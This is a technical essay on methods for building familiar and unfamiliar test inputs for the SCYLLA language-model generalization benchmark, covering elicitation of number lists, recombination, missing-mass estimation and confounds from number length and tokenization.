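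With single replies, the median model passed the tests for 7% of the distributions, or one in 15, and the best model passed for 40%. With separate calls, ten of the 11 models passed for none. With 1,000 numbers, the tests are strict enough to detect small errors that a tester might not care about. The researchers also measured how far the numbers would have to move, on average, to match the target. When the target was numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, this distance was about 0.01 in the best single replies and at least 0.15 with separate calls, compared with 0.25 for answering 0.5 every time.

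This study and Jang and colleagues' both found that a model samples better when it can see its earlier answers. They differ on how good the result is, probably because 20 coin flips are much easier to balance than 1,000 decimals from a complicated distribution. When Zhao and colleagues had two models write replies of increasing length, the numbers first got closer to the target distribution and then drifted away, most clearly beyond 1,000 numbers. SCYLLA's instruction to write as many lists as possible could produce replies that long, since 200 lists of ten numbers contain 2,000 numbers. Zhao and colleagues didn't test lists, but a tester could check for drift by comparing the first and last quarters of long replies.

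Another of their experiments shows that a pool of examples can have roughly the right average and still leave out familiar values. They asked six models to write 1,000 separate descriptions of a person in a coat, with heights following a bell curve with a mean of 169 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The average heights were reasonable, from 171.3 to 173.0 cm, but the standard deviations were only 0.9 to 5.6 cm. Under the requested distribution, about 18% of people would be shorter than 160 cm. Llama 3.3, which had the narrowest spread, would hardly ever produce such a height, so a tester who relied on its examples would wrongly class 158 cm as unfamiliar.

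### Asking for the probabilities

Zhang and colleagues developed verbalized sampling to recover the variety that tuning suppresses. The user asks for five jokes about coffee and a probability for each, instead of asking for one joke. The standard prompt tells the model to sample at random from the full distribution. Another version asks only for answers with a probability below 10%, which a tester could use to look for less common values.

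They also counted how often the names of the US states occur in RedPajama, a public corpus of training text, and asked Claude 4 Sonnet for states with probabilities. Averaged over ten trials, the model's stated probabilities had a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12 from the corpus frequencies. Like total variation distance, this divergence is 0 when two distributions are identical, and a value of 0.12 implies a total variation distance of at most about 0.25. When the researchers asked for one state at a time, the model mostly repeated a few, such as California and Texas.

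They then extended the comparison to 40 questions of this kind, each with at least 20 correct answers. This time they ignored the stated probabilities and counted how often each answer appeared among 100 responses. On average across the models they tested, verbalized sampling came closer to the RedPajama frequencies than asking for single answers or plain lists did.

This is encouraging, but the comparison used RedPajama as a substitute for the models' own training data, because Anthropic hasn't published what Claude was trained on. State names are also an easy case because larger states get more mentions. A model that knows the states' populations could use them to guess plausible frequencies, even if it hadn't learned how often each name appeared in its training data. It has no similar clue to how often different numbers appear in lists to be sorted.

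SCYLLA may gain little from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a prompt that just asks for all the answers, and measured what share of the possible answers each covered. With 100 answers from GPT-4o, the simple prompt covered 92.80% and the original verbalized sampling prompt 77.62%. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the figures were 92.44% and 89.30%. Coverage matters more to SCYLLA than exact frequencies, because a value enters the complement set only if the model never produced it. A tester who wants to know which familiar values are most common has more reason to ask for probabilities.

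### Training a model to sample what it states

Developers may be able to correct the problem in training. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. When a prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the model gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Yet for five of six common distribution types, it correctly named the type and its parameters at least 90% of the time. The best method without training removed only 19% of the sampling error.

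A normal training reward scores each answer separately, which doesn't work here, because neither heads nor tails is wrong on its own. The researchers therefore generated a group of answers to the same prompt and rewarded each one according to how common it was among the others:

reward = 2 × (target share of this answer − its share among the other answers)

Suppose the target is 70% A and 30% B, and a group of 11 answers contains ten As and one B. For each A, nine of the ten other answers are also A, so its reward is 2 × (0.7 − 0.9) = −0.4. For the B, none of the others match, so its reward is 2 × (0.3 − 0) = 0.6. Training makes B more likely until the shares are close to the target.

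One to three hours of training on a GPU lowered the probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still eight times the target. On types of distribution that the model had not been trained on, the median distance remained 0.38 above what chance would produce.

A tester can't use this method to recover training frequencies, because the reward requires a known target and the tester doesn't know those frequencies. If developers adopt the method, SCYLLA's prompt might become less informative, because models would follow the word "randomly" more closely. GPT-5.4's 59 different numbers may reflect a small shift in that direction, whatever the cause.

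### What a tester can do

When the developer has released a base model, the tester can collect examples from it as well as from the instruction-tuned version. Base models follow stated distributions more closely, and conversational training has not changed their outputs. But they usually need a few examples in the prompt to show what a reply should look like, and they may copy the numbers or lengths in those examples. Changing the examples between calls reduces this risk. The tester would still evaluate the instruction-tuned model and use the base model only to help decide which values are familiar.

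Using several prompts with different wording also helps. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues randomly changed the order of the answer options, the phrasing of the question and the position of the personal description. This reduced the average distance to the real results from 0.46 to 0.36. Superficial changes to spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. On open-ended questions, which have no options to reorder, rephrasing increased the variety of answers about as much as having 2.7 times as many equally likely answers would.

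More variety does not guarantee a better match with the training data, and there may be no prompt that produces the distribution a tester wants. In *Distribution Prompting*, Wang, Zhu and Shi (2025) used a computer search to find prompts that would make a model's next-word probabilities match a chosen target. They came close when the target was concentrated on very few words or spread over nearly all words, but had much more trouble with targets in between. Untrained models showed the same pattern, so at least part of the limit seems to come from how the models are built.

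The tester can then compare the pools with total variation distance. Suppose one prompt yields 20% single-digit numbers, 75% two-digit numbers and 5% larger ones, and a second prompt yields 35%, 60% and 5%. The distance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15 + 0) = 0.15. To see whether chance could explain this distance, the tester can randomly split the replies to the first prompt in half and calculate the distance between the halves. Each reply should stay whole, because lists from the same reply influence one another. If the halves differ by only 0.02, the wording of the prompt has changed the pool.

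Finally, the tester can build separate familiar and unfamiliar test sets from each pool and publish the range of results alongside the average. It would also help to report how many numbers appeared in every pool and how many in only one. Numbers that the model wrote in response to every prompt are safer choices for the familiar set, while those it wrote for only one prompt probably belong in neither set.

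## Recombining familiar elements into new examples

Recombining numbers from a model's own examples produces new lists that contain only familiar numbers. These lists can help show whether the model has trouble with the numbers themselves or with their arrangement.

### Three possible test sets

| Test set | Numbers | Arrangement | Example | Role in SCYLLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole elicited examples | Familiar | The model's own | [5, 10, 15, 20] | ID inputs |
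| Recombined examples | Familiar | New | [20, 7, 12, 56] | None |
| Examples with new elements | Unfamiliar | New | [7341, 2086, 958, 6617] | OOD inputs |

Qi and colleagues use the model's examples whole for the ID set. Their paper doesn't describe recombining familiar elements, and the instructions they published with their code don't mention it.

SCYLLA's OOD inputs therefore differ from its ID inputs in both their numbers and their arrangements. Suppose a model gets 90% of the whole examples right and 60% of the lists with new numbers. The 30-point drop could come from the new numbers, from the loss of the model's usual arrangements, or from both. A recombined set would help separate these effects. If the model got 87% of the recombined lists right, the new arrangements would account for 3 points of the drop and the new numbers for 27. If it got 63% right, the arrangements would account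 for 27 points and the numbers for 3.

### Drawing the numbers independently

The simplest way to recombine is to draw a length n from the lengths in the pool, then draw n numbers from the pool independently, so that common numbers come up more often. The probability of getting a particular list x is:

p(x) = p(n) × p(e₁) × p(e₂) × … × p(eₙ)

Here p(n) is the share of lists with length n, and p(e₁) is the share of elements equal to the first number in the list. In the earlier toy pool, two of the three lists have four numbers, so p(4) is 2/3. The numbers 5, 10, 15 and 20 each make up 1/13 of the elements. The chance of drawing [5, 10, 15, 20] is therefore 2/3 × (1/13)⁴, or about 1 in 43,000, although it was one of only three lists the model wrote.

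The rule keeps every number but loses the pattern of counting up in fives, along with more general features of the lists. One of the two four-number lists in the toy pool is in ascending order, but only 2.3% of the four-number lists drawn by this rule would be. None of the original lists repeats a number, but about 45% of the new four-number lists would. Repeats are less common with a realistic pool, but if it held the whole numbers from 0 to 100 in equal shares, 14% of six-number lists would contain one.

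This hardly matters for some tasks, such as finding the smallest number in a list, which is the same in any order. But other tasks depend on structure that independent draws destroy. SCYLLA's example input for finding the most frequent number is 9, 17, 25, 9, 25, 9, 17. Most recombined lists of six would have no repeats, and so no single most frequent number. For finding the longest set of consecutive numbers, the example is 45, 12, 46, 13, 14, 15, 47, 48, which contains both 12 to 15 and 45 to 48. Only about 3% of random eight-number lists with values up to 100 would contain even three consecutive numbers. A model might do better or worse on the recombined lists just because they pose a different problem. OOD lists have the same weakness if a tester fills them at random, since numbers drawn from nearly 10,000 values almost never repeat or are consecutive.

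A tester can preserve more structure by shuffling each elicited list instead. The list [5, 10, 15, 20] has 24 possible orders, all with the same values and sum. Shuffling also keeps any repeats, so it suits the task of finding the most frequent number. A tester can also choose each number from those that followed the previous one in the pool. In the toy pool, 10 always follows 5, 15 follows 10 and 20 follows 15, so a list that began with 5 would copy the original. A larger pool would allow more variety, but rules that preserve more structure generally still produce lists that are less new.

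In a table of distances between cities, the tester should draw each distance once and copy it into both of its cells.

### Why most recombined lists are new, and why that may not matter

With 101 possible values, there are 101⁶ lists of six numbers, or about 1.06 × 10¹². Even a billion distinct lists in the training data would cover less than 0.1% of the possibilities. If all values were equally common, the chance that any of 256 recombined lists appeared in a pool of 10,000 lists would be about 1 in 400,000.

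Shorter lists are less certain to be new. There are only about 104 million lists of four numbers, so a billion training examples could include most of them. Some patterns are also more common than others in real lists, and a model's training data surely contains 1, 2, 3, 4 many times.

Finding the smallest number in a list can be easy for a model even if that list has never appeared before. For [31, 8, 64, 22, 90, 17], the model can compare 31 with 8, then 8 with 64, and so on. There are only 10,201 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 100, and a model has probably seen nearly all of them in some form. If it has learned to compare two numbers and remember the smaller one, it doesn't matter whether anyone has written these six numbers together before. A new arrangement could cause errors, however, if the model has instead learned typical answers for typical lists.

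### Matching the elements while changing the combinations

In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019) developed a more exact way to separate familiar parts from familiar combinations. They call the parts atoms and the combinations compounds. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", a test question could be "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines the same names, verbs and question forms in a new way.

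Their method divides a dataset into training and test examples so that the atoms are about equally frequent in both, while the compounds differ as much as possible. To measure this, they use the Chernoff coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with nothing in common. If pₖ is the share of item k in the training set and qₖ is its share in the test set, then:

C_α = Σ pₖ^α × qₖ^(1−α)

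atom divergence = 1 − C₀.₅, calculated over atoms

compound divergence = 1 − C₀.₁, calculated over compounds

Suppose the training set has equal numbers of the lists [12, 45] and [7, 89], and the test set has equal numbers of [12, 89] and [7, 45]. Each of the four numbers makes up a quarter of both sets, so C₀.₅ is 4 × √(¼ × ¼) = 1 and the atom divergence is 0. No pair occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

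Keysers and colleagues used α = 0.5 for atoms because they wanted atom frequencies to match between training and test. For compounds they used α = 0.1, so that a compound counts as largely familiar once it has appeared in training, even if it was fairly rare there. Suppose one pair makes up 10% of the training compounds and all of the test compounds. The divergence is then 1 − 0.1^0.1, or about 0.21, whereas with α = 0.5 it would be 0.68.

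They built the two sets one example at a time, choosing each example to keep both divergences close to their targets. Sometimes they removed an example, which helps the procedure recover from a poor early choice. They applied this procedure to two datasets, CFQ and SCAN. CFQ contains 239,357 English questions, which a model must translate into database queries. SCAN contains commands such as "turn left twice and jump", which a model must turn into a sequence of actions. The atoms were the rules that generate the examples, and the compounds were combinations of those rules.

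The researchers trained three kinds of neural network from scratch, including the Transformer, the design behind current language models. They compared a random division of the data with one that had an atom divergence of at most 0.02 and a compound divergence of about 0.7. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Network | CFQ, random | CFQ, new compounds | SCAN, random | SCAN, new compounds |
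|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention | 97.4 | 14.9 | 99.9 | 6.1 |
| Transformer | 98.5 | 17.9 | 100.0 | 1.1 |
| Universal Transformer | 98.0 | 18.9 | 99.9 | 1.2 |

These drops are large, given that the networks had been trained on every atom. The test examples were also somewhat longer than the training examples, but across different splits of CFQ, the difference in length accounted for only 11% to 22% of the variation in accuracy, while compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88%.

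Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, dispute that compound divergence explains the difficulty. They argue that generalization depends instead on how many kinds of construction the training data contain. For example, "a cat" and "the mice" are the same kind of noun phrase, while "a cat on a mat" is another. They generated more than a hundred versions of SCAN and added plurals, adjectives and verb tenses to another dataset. Models trained on more diverse data generalized better to both words and phrases in new positions. If they are right, low scores on small artificial datasets may be a poor guide to how well a model generalizes after training on much of the web, where numbers appear in a huge variety of settings.

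The method doesn't require a formal grammar. *Sequential Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2024) used 97 verb classes and 300 noun classes as atoms, and accepted a data split only if atom divergence was below 0.02 and compound divergence was above 0.6.

For number lists, drawing elements independently already keeps their frequencies close to those in the pool, apart from chance variation. New compounds are easier to find among triples of neighbouring numbers than among pairs. A pool of 10,000 lists with 100,000 elements contains 90,000 pairs. If these were spread evenly over the 10,201 possible pairs, each would appear almost nine times, so hardly any pair would be new. The pool contains only 80,000 triples out of about a million possible ones, so more than 90% would be unused. A tester could therefore look for lists made of new triples. However, the tester would know only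 that a triple was missing from the pool, whereas Keysers and colleagues knew exactly what their networks had trained on.

### An experiment with reordered letters

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) compared all three kinds of test on models with known training data. They trained models from scratch on short strings of letters, so a string corresponds to a list in SCYLLA and a letter to an element. The models ranged from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, the values a model learns in training.

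The main tasks combined two operations. The first replaces each letter with the one 13 places later in the alphabet, returning to A after Z. The second moves the first letter to the end. Applied in that order, they turn APPL into NCCY and then CCYN. The models had to write the intermediate string as well as the answer, to imitate step-by-step reasoning. An exact match required every letter to be right.

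| Test strings | Example, if ABCD was in training | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to training strings | ABCD | 100% |
| Same letters in a new order | BCDA | 0% |
| Letters absent from the training strings | NNNQ | 0% |

On this evidence, the models handled familiar letters in a new order no better than new letters. That is surprising, because a model that had learned to replace A with N should be able to do so anywhere in a string. In one failure, the researchers trained a model only on strings of letters from A to M, then asked it to move the first letter of NNNQ to the end. It wrote AACE instead of NNQN, apparently reverting to letters from its training strings.

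The same may not be true of recombined number lists. The 100% score came from strings in the model's training data, so the model could have stored the answers, whereas most of SCYLLA's longer ID lists have probably never appeared in the training data. The letters may also have been less familiar than they seem. Zhao, Tan and colleagues' formal measure of novelty counts a letter as new if it never appeared at that position in a training string. A pool of 100,000 numbers would contain most familiar values at most positions many times.

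The researchers also recombined the operations. They trained a model on three of the four possible sequences of two operations and tested it on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. The intermediate string was right every time, but the final answer was right only 0.01% of the time, because the model carried out the wrong second step. When they trained a model on two different operations in one order and tested it on the reverse order, it got every final answer right despite getting every intermediate string wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the model could apply them in the order it had learned and still reach the correct answer. A tester who checks only final answers, as in most benchmarks, could mistake this for generalization.

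A small amount of further training often fixed the failures. Including the new operations in about 0.015% of the additional training data was enough to fix failures on them. Accuracy on reordered strings recovered quickly when the additional examples were close to the test strings, but stayed at its lowest level when the examples were three edits away.

### Do the results apply to large language models?

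Zhao, Tan and colleagues concluded that step-by-step reasoning is largely pattern matching that breaks down outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem. If errors cost between 0 and B, the expected cost on test inputs is, with high probability, no greater than:

average training cost + 2B × (total variation distance between training and test data) + a small term for sampling error

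This is only an upper limit. When the test strings never occur in training, the total variation distance is 1, so the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible loss. The theorem is then consistent with any result from perfect accuracy to complete failure. This also applies to a recombined list that never appeared in training as a whole, no matter how familiar its numbers are.

Sean Goedecke doubted that a toy example could support broad conclusions about reasoning models. His first objection was that reasoning probably requires language, which the letter strings lack. This seems a good reason to doubt claims about reasoning in general. It applies less to SCYLLA, whose tasks are also simple operations on symbols.

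The researchers also took two larger models that had already learned from ordinary text, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, trained them further on the letter tasks, and tested them on a new combination of familiar operations. LLaMA got 8.52% right and Qwen 0.01%, compared with 100% on the combinations they had practised. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the failures. But the additional training used about 3 million examples in one rigid format (24,000 steps of 128 examples each), which may have taught the models to follow that format whatever the question was. The researchers acknowledged that their artificial tasks may not capture the variety of natural language, and that they could not measure how far a test differs from a commercial model's undisclosed training data.

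In SCYLLA's own results, however, OpenAI's o1-mini answered every OOD question correctly on simple tasks such as finding the smallest number, even though both the numbers and their arrangements were meant to be unfamiliar. This suggests that a new arrangement doesn't always make a model fail on simple tasks. Arrangement might matter more on harder tasks or with weaker models, and testing 256 recombined lists per task would be an easy way to find out.

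## Sampling unfamiliar inputs from the values a model did not produce

Qi and colleagues fill their OOD lists from the complement set, the allowed numbers that the model did not write. This is easy to do, but a familiar number can be missing from the model's examples by chance, and the numbers that remain are mostly longer than the ones the model wrote.

### Building the lists

With U for the universal set and E for the set of distinct elicited numbers, the procedure is:

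```
U = every whole number from 0 to 9,999
E = every distinct number in the pool
complement = U with the numbers in E removed

for each list in the pool:
    n = the length of the list
    draw n numbers at random from complement
    save them as one unfamiliar list
```

For the toy pool, the complement set has 9,988 numbers, and the unfamiliar counterparts of its three lists might be:

- [7341, 2086, 958, 6617]
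- [4120, 66, 8093, 371, 5528]
- [9034, 1287, 7450, 3619]

The number 66 counts as unfamiliar here only because the pool is small. The complement set contains 88 numbers below 100, and about 4% of five-number lists drawn from it would include at least one such number.

If U is small, familiar numbers that the elicitation missed make up a larger share of the complement set, but if U ran into the billions, nearly every OOD number would be extremely long. Qi and colleagues recommend looking through the elicited numbers before choosing U. They found that 0 to 9,999 was wide enough for every model they tested, and they kept the upper limit low so that numbers would not split into too many extra tokens, the pieces in which a model reads text.

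### Familiar values that the pool missed

If a value has probability p, the chance that N independent draws all miss it is (1 − p)ᴺ. For p = 0.00001 and N = 100,000, this is the 37% given earlier. Reducing it to 5% would take about 3/p draws, or 300,000 in this case. A pool of 100,000 would miss a value ten times rarer 90% of the time.

This matters most if a model spreads some of its probability thinly over many values. Suppose it writes numbers from 0 to 100 in 90% of cases and divides the other 10% evenly among the remaining 9,899 values in U. Each of those has a probability of about 0.00001, so a pool of 100,000 numbers would contain about 6,300 of them and miss about 3,600 by chance. The complement set would consist of the missed values, even though the model is equally likely to write the others. It would therefore not be a list of the model's least familiar numbers, although the comparison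 could still work because the familiar lists would mostly contain numbers up to 100.

A tester can reduce the role of luck by setting a threshold. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), a paper on machine learning with sensor data, extends the study of unseen cases to cases that a system has seen too few times to handle reliably. A tester using SCYLLA might similarly count a number as familiar if the model wrote it at least ten times and as unfamiliar if the model never wrote it. The tester would leave out numbers that occurred one to nine times, along with any elicited lists that contain them. This makes the familiar set cleaner, but familiar numbers that the model never wrote would still be counted as unfamiliar.

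### Estimating how much is missing

A tester can't see which values the pool missed, but can estimate how often the model would write them. The missing mass is the total probability of all values that have not yet appeared. In other words, it is the chance that the next number the model writes will be new to the pool. The Good–Turing estimate of it is very simple:

missing mass ≈ number of values that occur exactly once / number of elements in the pool

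I. J. Good published the method in 1953. It came from his work with Alan Turing on wartime code breaking at Bletchley Park (*Besting Good–Turing*, 2025).

In the toy pool of 13 elements, 11 of the 12 distinct values occur once. The estimated probability that the next number would be new is therefore 11/13, or about 85%, so the pool is far too small. If 300 values occurred once in a pool of 100,000 elements, the estimate would be 0.3%.

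The formula works because a value that appears once came close to not appearing at all. In N + 1 independent draws, a value with probability p occurs exactly once with probability (N + 1) × p × (1 − p)ᴺ. Adding this up over all values and dividing by N + 1 gives:

Σ p × (1 − p)ᴺ

*Forking* (2026) shows that this is exactly the expected missing mass after N draws. The usual estimate divides by N instead, so it describes a pool with one element fewer. The difference is negligible for 100,000 elements, but for a single element the usual estimate is always 100%.

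In the example with 9,899 thinly spread values, about 3,640 would occur exactly once. The estimate would be 3.6%, which matches the combined probability of the 3,600 missed values.

With independent draws, the true missing mass also tends to stay close to its expected value. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites a 2003 result that, for N draws, the chance of a deviation larger than ε in either direction is at most exp(−Nε²). For 100,000 draws and a deviation of one percentage point, this bound is about 0.005%.

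SCYLLA's numbers are not independent, because the model writes many lists in one reply. If it repeats a list, numbers that would have occurred once occur twice, and the estimate is too low. A safer version treats each reply as a single draw and divides the number of values that appear in only one reply by the number of replies. With 250 such values in 500 replies, the next reply should contain about 0.5 new values on average.

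The tester can also estimate how many new values a second pool of the same size would add. The estimate is the number of values that occur once in the first pool, minus the number that occur twice, plus the number that occur three times, and so on. For the toy pool this is 11 − 1 = 10, so another 13 numbers should add about ten new values. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version of this estimate to judge how many items, such as mathematical theorems, a model knows but has not yet written. It divides the number of items seen by the estimated total, seen and unseen. A tester could calculate the same ratio for a pool of numbers and stop collecting when it gets close to 1.

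### Absent from the output but common in the training data

A missing mass of zero would show that the tester had collected every value the model writes in reply to this prompt. It would not be direct evidence about training, because a number could appear millions of times in the training data without the model ever writing it in a short random list.

Years are an example. Qi and colleagues printed four OOD number lists in an appendix, which include 1976 and 1993, and both numbers must be very common in web text. If E contains the numbers from 0 to 100, the years from 1900 to 2026 make up 1.3% of the complement set, and about 9% of seven-number lists would contain at least one of them. Other four-digit numbers, such as 1000, 1024 and 5000, are common for different reasons.

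It isn't clear how much this familiarity helps. The number 1993 may appear in a model's training data mostly in dates and rarely in sums, in which case it could reasonably count as unfamiliar for a summing task. The tester can avoid the question by removing years, round numbers and powers of two from the complement set, which would leave more than 9,000 values.

A number's presence in the pool is therefore better evidence of familiarity than its absence is of unfamiliarity. If a model writes "37" thousands of times, it has almost certainly learned to treat 37 as a normal list element. If it never writes "7,341", the cause could be rarity in training, the wording of the prompt or instruction tuning. This uncertainty matters most when claiming that a particular number is unfamiliar.

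### Unfamiliar numbers are also longer

The most serious problem is that unfamiliar numbers tend to have more digits than familiar ones, which would be true even if the tester had a perfect list of familiar numbers. If E consists of the numbers from 0 to 100, its complement has 9,899 values. Of these, 899 have three digits and 9,000 (about 91%) have four. The average number of digits is 1.9 in E and 3.9 in the complement. All 26 numbers in the four lists that Qi and colleagues printed have four digits.

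SCYLLA keeps the lists the same length. This controls for how many numbers the model must handle, but not for how hard each number is to work with. Some tasks, for example, ask for numbers that add up to a target. For the example input in the paper's task descriptions, the model could answer with 4 + 9 + 16 + 33 = 62. For one of the OOD inputs, it had to find 7,679 + 4,331 + 4,301 + 1,993 = 18,304. A person would also find the second sum harder, because the numbers are larger and not because they are unfamiliar.

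Small differences in difficulty add up when a task has many steps. Suppose a model must check 20 combinations before it finds the right one. If it adds short numbers correctly 99.9% of the time, it checks all 20 without a mistake 98% of the time. If it adds long numbers correctly 97% of the time, that falls to 54%.

Problems with larger numbers also have fewer correct answers. A list of 13 numbers contains 715 groups of four. With numbers up to 100, the group sums lie between 0 and 400, so many groups share a sum and a target may have several correct answers. With numbers up to 9,999, the sums are spread over nearly 40,000 values, and most targets have only one correct answer. A model that guesses well is therefore more likely to be right when the numbers are small.

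The effect should vary by task. A model often needs only the first digits to find the smallest number in a list, because two random four-digit numbers have different first digits 89% of the time. It needs only the last digits to find numbers whose sum is a multiple of ten. Exact sums require all the digits, and SCYLLA's exact-sum tasks with three or more numbers are among those Qi and colleagues class as more complex. Some of the extra difficulty they attribute to complexity and unfamiliarity could therefore come from longer arithmetic.

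### How models split numbers into tokens

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before a model reads it. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits.

| Tokenizer | 37 | 958 | 7341 |
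|---|---|---|---|
| One digit per token | 3, 7 | 9, 5, 8 | 7, 3, 4, 1 |
| Up to three digits per token | 37 | 958 | 734, 1 |

Going from two digits to four doubles the number of tokens with both kinds of tokenizer. With the second kind, four-digit numbers are also the shortest that have to be split. The token 734 normally means seven hundred and thirty-four, but in 7341 it means seven thousand, three hundred and forty. A model that compared only the first tokens of 958 and 7341 would wrongly choose 958 as the larger number.

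*TokEval* (2026) scores tokenizers on this problem by comparing their splits with groups of three digits counted from the right, as in 7,341. Splitting that number into 734 and 1 scores 0, and splitting it into single digits scores 0.5. An unsplit three-digit number scores 1.

There is some evidence that awkward splits cause errors. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the numbers in an arithmetic problem had a multiple of three digits, which left no token of one or two digits. The pattern was clearest for longer numbers, so it may be weak for four-digit ones. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations* cites earlier experiments in which grouping digits from the right, or splitting every number into single digits, improved arithmetic.

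Other results don't fit a simple rule. In *AI-rithmetic*, models with one token per digit made more errors in lining up the columns of a sum, even though their splits are perfectly regular. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. The model with three digits per token learned to represent useful properties, such as whether a number is even, while the model with most six-digit numbers as single tokens learned none of them. Splitting a number can therefore help, perhaps because the model gets more practice with each piece.

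The tokenizer may hardly matter for simple sums. In *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three base models with multi-digit tokens scored 99% to 100% on addition, and Gemma 2 9B, which has one token per digit, scored 98.5%. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) similarly treats tokenization as one of several factors. It found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in its comparison with one token per digit, did poorly on arithmetic problems with unusually formatted numbers, but concluded that tokenization alone could not explain this.

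The number of digits in a number can affect a model's performance separately from how the number is split into tokens. *It Ain't That Bad* found that small models trained on arithmetic with numbers of a fixed length solved new problems of that length but failed on longer ones. Large commercial models have certainly read many four-digit numbers, so they shouldn't fail so completely. Still, the result is a reason to compare numbers of equal length whenever possible.

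### Making the two sets equally hard

Qi and colleagues limited the size of the numbers but did not report a comparison between sets matched for digit or token count. Several controls are possible, but a tester can't just choose two-digit numbers from the complement set, because a large pool usually leaves almost none there.

The easiest check is to rerun the test with a universal set of 0 to 999. If E contains the numbers from 0 to 100, this leaves 899 unfamiliar values, all with three digits. For a model like Llama 3, every number in the test is then a single token. If the accuracy gap nearly disappears, the original gap probably came from splitting numbers into several tokens or from the fourth digit. If the gap stays about the same, neither can be the main cause.

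A stricter test uses four-digit numbers for both the familiar and unfamiliar sets. The tester asks the model for lists of four-digit numbers, treats the ones it writes often as familiar, and draws the unfamiliar ones from the rest of the range 1000 to 9999. The familiar set would probably contain many round numbers, such as 2000 and 1500, which are easy to add. The same problem affected Razeghi and colleagues' results for 10, 20 and 50. The tester should therefore exclude round numbers or give both sets the same mix of final digits.

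For tasks that depend on order, the tester can copy the pattern of each familiar list. In [12, 45, 7, 89], the first number is the second smallest, the next is the third smallest, and so on. If the tester draws 958, 2086, 6617 and 7341, arranging them in the same pattern gives [2086, 6617, 958, 7341]. The smallest number is in the same place in both lists, and sorting them requires the same moves. Replacing equal numbers with equal numbers also preserves any repeats, which random draws from the complement set would almost always lose.

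This doesn't make sums equally hard, so the tester needs to test addition separately. One option is to give the model four numbers from an unfamiliar list and ask only for their total. If it nearly always answers correctly, addition errors are unlikely to explain a large drop on the full task. Wu and colleagues similarly checked that GPT-4 could count in base 9.

SCYLLA's own tasks offer another check. For groups of three numbers, groups of four numbers and subsets of any size, one task requires an exact sum and another requires a sum divisible by ten. If accuracy falls much further on the exact-sum tasks, long addition is a likely reason. The comparison isn't perfect, because many more groups have a sum divisible by ten than have one particular sum, and a model may add the full numbers even when it needs only their last digits.

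Finally, the tester can record the number of digits, tokens and correct answers for every test item, then use statistics to estimate the effect of familiarity with these held equal. This works only if the familiar and unfamiliar sets overlap in these properties. If every familiar number has two digits and every unfamiliar one has four, the tester can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of length.

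### Programs written by a model and programs drawn from a grammar

There are too many possible computer programs for a tester to list them all and subtract the model's examples. In *Evaluating the Generalization Capabilities of Large Language Models on Code Reasoning*, Yang, Vasilakis and colleagues (2025) used other methods to get unfamiliar programs. The models they tested had to read a short Python program and an input, then predict the output.

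For the familiar set, they asked GPT-4o to list 100 common operations on lists, such as merging two lists, and added 12 sorting and search methods themselves. GPT-4o then wrote a program and three test inputs for each. For the unfamiliar set, they defined a small programming language with basic list operations, generated random programs from its grammar, and translated 100 of them into Python. The grammar allows so many combinations that any one program is unlikely to have appeared in training. The operations are ordinary, so these programs are more like recombined lists than lists of new numbers.

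The researchers also made an altered version of each program by changing one detail, for instance replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or "less than" with "less than or equal to". The altered program had to run without errors and produce a different output. When several changes met these conditions, they chose the one that made the program execute the set of lines most similar to the original's. This kept the two versions about equally complex, a kind of control that SCYLLA lacks.

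They tested ten models released between November 2023 and March 2025. Besides accuracy, they measured reversion, which is how often a model gives the original program's output when asked about the altered one. Results for five of the models, in per cent, were:

| Model | GPT-4o's programs, original | GPT-4o's programs, altered | Reversion on altered | Grammar programs, original | Grammar programs, altered |
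|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 91.7 | 37.3 | 54.0 | 45.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 99.6 | 73.4 | 26.1 | 85.7 | 87.2 |
| GPT-4o | 100.0 | 80.1 | 16.0 | 91.3 | 93.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 0.6 | 97.7 | 98.9 |
| o3-mini | 100.0 | 99.9 | 0.0 | 98.7 | 98.5 |

DeepSeek-Coder 33B was twice as accurate on GPT-4o's programs as on the grammar programs. On its own, this is as hard to interpret as a drop in accuracy on four-digit numbers, because the grammar programs have uninformative names such as "v1" and often do strange things. The altered programs are better evidence. Changing one detail lowered the model's accuracy by 54 points on GPT-4o's programs but hardly lowered it on the grammar programs, so the changes did not make programs harder in general.

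Reversion is even more informative. A model that makes a mistake because a program is hard is unlikely to give the exact output of a different program, but a model that recognizes a standard sorting program and gives its usual output would do exactly that. Reversion could also be caused by the meaningful names GPT-4o gave its programs, such as "binary_search". After the change, these names could mislead a model that was otherwise following the code closely.

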